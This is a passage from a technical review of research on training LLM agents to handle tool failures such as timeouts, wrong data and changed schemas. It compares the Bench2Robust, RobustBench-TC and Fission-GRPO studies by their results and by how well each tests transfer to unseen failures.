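*Bench2Robust*, which a team at Amazon published in August 2026, puts software between the agent and its tools to create nine kinds of failure.

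| Visibility | Failures | What happens to the call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit | Timeout, rate limit, server error, rejected credentials, malformed response, changed schema | It doesn't run, and the agent gets an error |
| Silent | Missing data, outdated data, wrong values | It runs, but the software alters the result |

Each call has a 40% chance of failing, with at most five failures per task and two in a row for the same tool. The team calls this test intentionally severe, but it makes retries safer than they often are in practice. If a request to cancel an order times out in the test, the order is always untouched, whereas a real service might have cancelled it before the timeout.

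Random failures alone don't determine what the agent should do, so the team also assigns each training task to one of three situations:

- **Retry.** The original route stays open, and the agent can finish by calling the same tools again.
- **Switch.** One route is blocked for the whole task, but an equivalent one works. The team added five retail tools for this purpose, including one that finds a product by name instead of by ID.
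- **Stop.** Every route is blocked, so the agent should hand the task to a person.

Training starts with only the first situation and ends with a mixture of 30% retry, 45% switch and 25% stop. The agent gets most of its reward for completing the task, loses some for long runs and repeated calls, and gets partial credit for correct actions in a failed run. It gets no reward for stopping correctly, because the team feared this would encourage agents to give up too soon. The tests also leave out the stop situation, so they can't show whether an agent learned when to stop.

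The team also gives the agent a "tool memory", which is text in its prompt. The text lists alternative tools, rules such as "retry at least once", and an estimate of how often runs recover after each kind of error from each tool:

Estimated recovery rate = α / (α + β)

α counts the runs that recovered, β counts those that didn't, and both start at a small value. If both start at 1 and seven of ten runs recover, the estimate is 8/12, or 67%.

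The team trained Qwen3-4B on 937 retail tasks and tested it on 402 others. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with the original set of tools, averaged over five evaluations. The relative loss is calculated from the two scores.

| Version | Clean | With failures | Relative loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 64.3 | 20.1 | 69% |
| Untrained, with memory | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43% |
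| Trained | 64.5 | 26.4 | 59% |
| Trained, with memory | 63.9 | 40.8 | 36% |

Training alone added 6.3 points under failures and didn't reduce the clean score. The memory added 16.8 points without any training. Similarly, in PALADIN, a written list of recoveries helped at least as much as training.

Part of the memory's gain depends on the benchmark's own grading of each run, which a deployed agent would rarely have. The software used this grading to update the estimates after each test task. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, the untrained model scored 23.2% without the memory, 37.8% with fixed estimates and 41.6% with updated ones, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the updates.

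The test tasks were new, but testing used the same nine types of failure as training, produced by the same software at the same rates. Some test tasks may also closely resemble training tasks. Most of the tasks come from a dataset with 473 ordinary retail requests and 473 ambiguous ones. If these are two versions of the same requests, one version could appear in training and the other in testing, and the team doesn't say whether the split prevented this.

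The gains from training shrank on other benchmarks. Without any memory, the model's score rose after training from 30.7% to 33.4% on airline tasks (about 16 more tasks out of 584), from 13.5% to 15.0% on BFCL (three more out of 200) and from 19.3% to 20.2% on telecom tasks (one more out of 114). All three gains could be due to chance, although they are in the same direction. Giving the untrained model a memory written for the new domain helped more, raising its scores to 36.6%, 16.5% and 21.1%.

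The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is also incomplete, because only the team's full system had the memory. On the full set, which includes the training tasks, ordinary training scored 23.0% under failures and the full system scored 45.9%. The untrained model with an updated memory scored 41.6%, so the team's training added only about 4 points. Nobody tested ordinary training with the memory, so it is unclear how much of those 4 points came from practising with failures.

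Better recovery also takes more tokens. In one evaluation with failures, the untrained model used about 70,000 tokens and completed 21.6% of tasks, while the trained model with memory used 117,000 and completed 43.8%. The trained model with memory completed about a fifth more tasks per token, but the team doesn't report token use for the trained model without memory.

### RobustBench-TC: tool errors left out of training

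AgentRobustBench, originally called RobustBench-TC, is a better test of new failures. Zhou and colleagues sort its 22 perturbations by the part of the agent's work that they change:

- **Observation (4 types):** typos and rewordings in what the agent reads.
- **Action (6 types):** duplicate or similar tools among the agent's options.
- **Reward (6 types):** misleading names or descriptions that affect which tool is the best choice, such as claims about cost or speed.
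- **Transition (6 types):** an error in place of the result of the agent's first tool call.

They trained a 3B model on the first three groups only. Their training examples were fixed texts in which no tool ran, so they couldn't include tool errors without building a new training environment. They expected no improvement on those errors.

The comparison model came from ToolRL, a public training recipe. Zhou and colleagues kept the recipe's settings and replaced its 4,000 clean examples with about as many perturbed ones. The training and test tasks came from different datasets. The table shows the percentage of correct responses after each error.

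| Error | Untrained | Clean training | Training with perturbations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timeout | 54.3 | 47.7 | 54.8 |
| Rate limit | 19.1 | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| Rejected credentials | 19.6 | 10.6 | 21.6 |
| Server error | 39.7 | 33.7 | 47.2 |
| Malformed response | 54.3 | 56.8 | 59.3 |
| Changed schema | 35.7 | 38.2 | 45.2 |
| Average | 37.1 | 32.3 | 41.2 |
| Clean score | 60.8 | 63.8 | 64.3 |

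Tool errors lowered average performance by 31.5 points after clean training and by 23.1 points after training with perturbations, a 27% smaller drop. A second model, trained on a roughly equal mix of clean and perturbed examples, averaged 42.6% after errors, so the result doesn't depend on a single training run.

This result is less impressive given that the untrained model lost 23.7 points, almost the same as the model trained with perturbations. Clean training had made the model more fragile, and adding perturbations mostly reversed that. The perturbation-trained model still gave correct responses after errors 4 points more often than the untrained one, but it also had a higher clean score. The choice between clean and perturbed examples may matter less than the choice between reinforcement learning and imitation. A model trained to imitate clean solutions responded correctly only 2.1%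 of the time.

Zhou and colleagues think the training made the agent more persistent. After an error, the clean-trained model gave up without making another call in 380 of 1,194 runs, compared with about 240 for the new model. Most of the difference became successes, and the rest became wrong calls.

This test always rewards retrying, because a single correct retry gets full credit even when the error message reports invalid or expired credentials. In practice, an agent with an expired password should usually stop and report it, as PALADIN's list of recoveries recommends. The test therefore shows that a tendency to retry carried over, but not that the agent learned to tell which errors a retry can fix. In a separate test of the clean-trained model, letting the timeout recur up to three times cut successful recoveries from 47.7% to 14.6%. Zhou and colleagues don't report this test for the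 model trained with perturbations.

A smaller experiment avoids the problem with retries. Zhou and colleagues trained one model on observation and action perturbations, and another on those plus reward perturbations, with equal amounts of data. They then tested both on reward perturbations. Clean training scored 18.8%, training without the reward group scored 23.0%, and training with it scored 30.3%. The share of the benefit that carried over is:

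Transfer = (score without practice on the tested group − clean-training score) / (score with practice − clean-training score)

This gives (23.0 − 18.8) / (30.3 − 18.8) = 0.37. Some robustness therefore carried over, but training on the other perturbations gave only a little over a third of the gain from training on all three groups, including the one tested.

Even the direct gain may partly reflect the benchmark's conventions. In one example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the agent can call either country_info.capital, which was correct in the clean task, or a new tool called cou_info.cap. The benchmark accepts only the new tool, and the agent can identify it only from its description. A model that learned to prefer abbreviated names would score better here without becoming more useful.

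### Learning from the agent's own mistakes

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, argue that a fixed collection of errors goes out of date as the model improves and starts making different mistakes, so their method uses the model's current mistakes. When the model makes a wrong call during training, a second model that has been given the right call writes a realistic error message. The first model then makes several new attempts from that point, and training rewards the better ones.

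The method trained Qwen3-8B on newly written tools modelled on BFCL's. On BFCL V4's multi-turn tasks, it raised the model's recovery rate by 5.7 points and its accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%. The model also gained up to 17.4 points on τ-bench and τ²-Bench, which have different tools and errors.

This is good evidence that practice with mistakes can help with new tools. But the mistakes are the agent's own, such as a wrong argument, and the error message often points to the fix. For example, one message says that the status parameter expects the value OPEN. A service outage or a false price gives the agent much less information about how to respond.

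### What a fair test needs

A fair test of transfer would use failure types, tasks, tools and a noise generator that were all absent from training. New tasks matter because the most harmful disturbances differed between Xu and colleagues' two benchmarks. The test would also compare the agent with one given ordinary training and the same amount of compute. It would report clean scores, repeated-run scores and cost together, because an agent can improve on one and get worse on another. For example, Wu and colleagues found that training with a 10% rate of tool errors lowered performance when the tools worked.

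| Condition | Chen and colleagues | *Bench2Robust* | Zhou and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New failure types | At most a few | No | Yes |
| New tasks | Not if the appendix is right | Yes | Yes |
| New tools | Not if the appendix is right | Only outside retail | Probably, since the datasets differ |
| New noise generator | Not stated | No | Yes, for tool errors |
| Ordinary training with equal compute | Same number of steps | Incomplete comparison | Same recipe, similar amount of data |
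| Clean scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated-run scores | Average and pass@4 | Average of five, no pass^k | No, one run |
| Cost of use | Tool calls and tokens, one domain | Tokens and steps, some versions | No |

None of the three studies meets every condition. Zhou and colleagues come closest on new failures, but their agents make one call and at most one retry. *Bench2Robust* has longer tasks and a better choice of situations but tests only familiar failures.

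Researchers could combine the two designs by using *Bench2Robust*'s tasks to train three versions of a model with equal compute: one on clean tasks, one on all the failures, and one on all but a held-out group of failures. The same transfer formula would give the share of the benefit that carried over to the held-out group. A result near 1 would support the trainers, and a result near 0 would support the sceptics.

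How well a test measures transfer to new failures depends on which failures researchers hold out of training. A timeout and a server error have different messages but often call for the same response, so an agent trained on one could handle the other just by retrying. A harder test would hold out every situation that requires switching tools, or every silent failure, and would give credit for stopping when no route remains. Once researchers publish the held-out failures, developers can train on them, so each new round of testing would need different ones.
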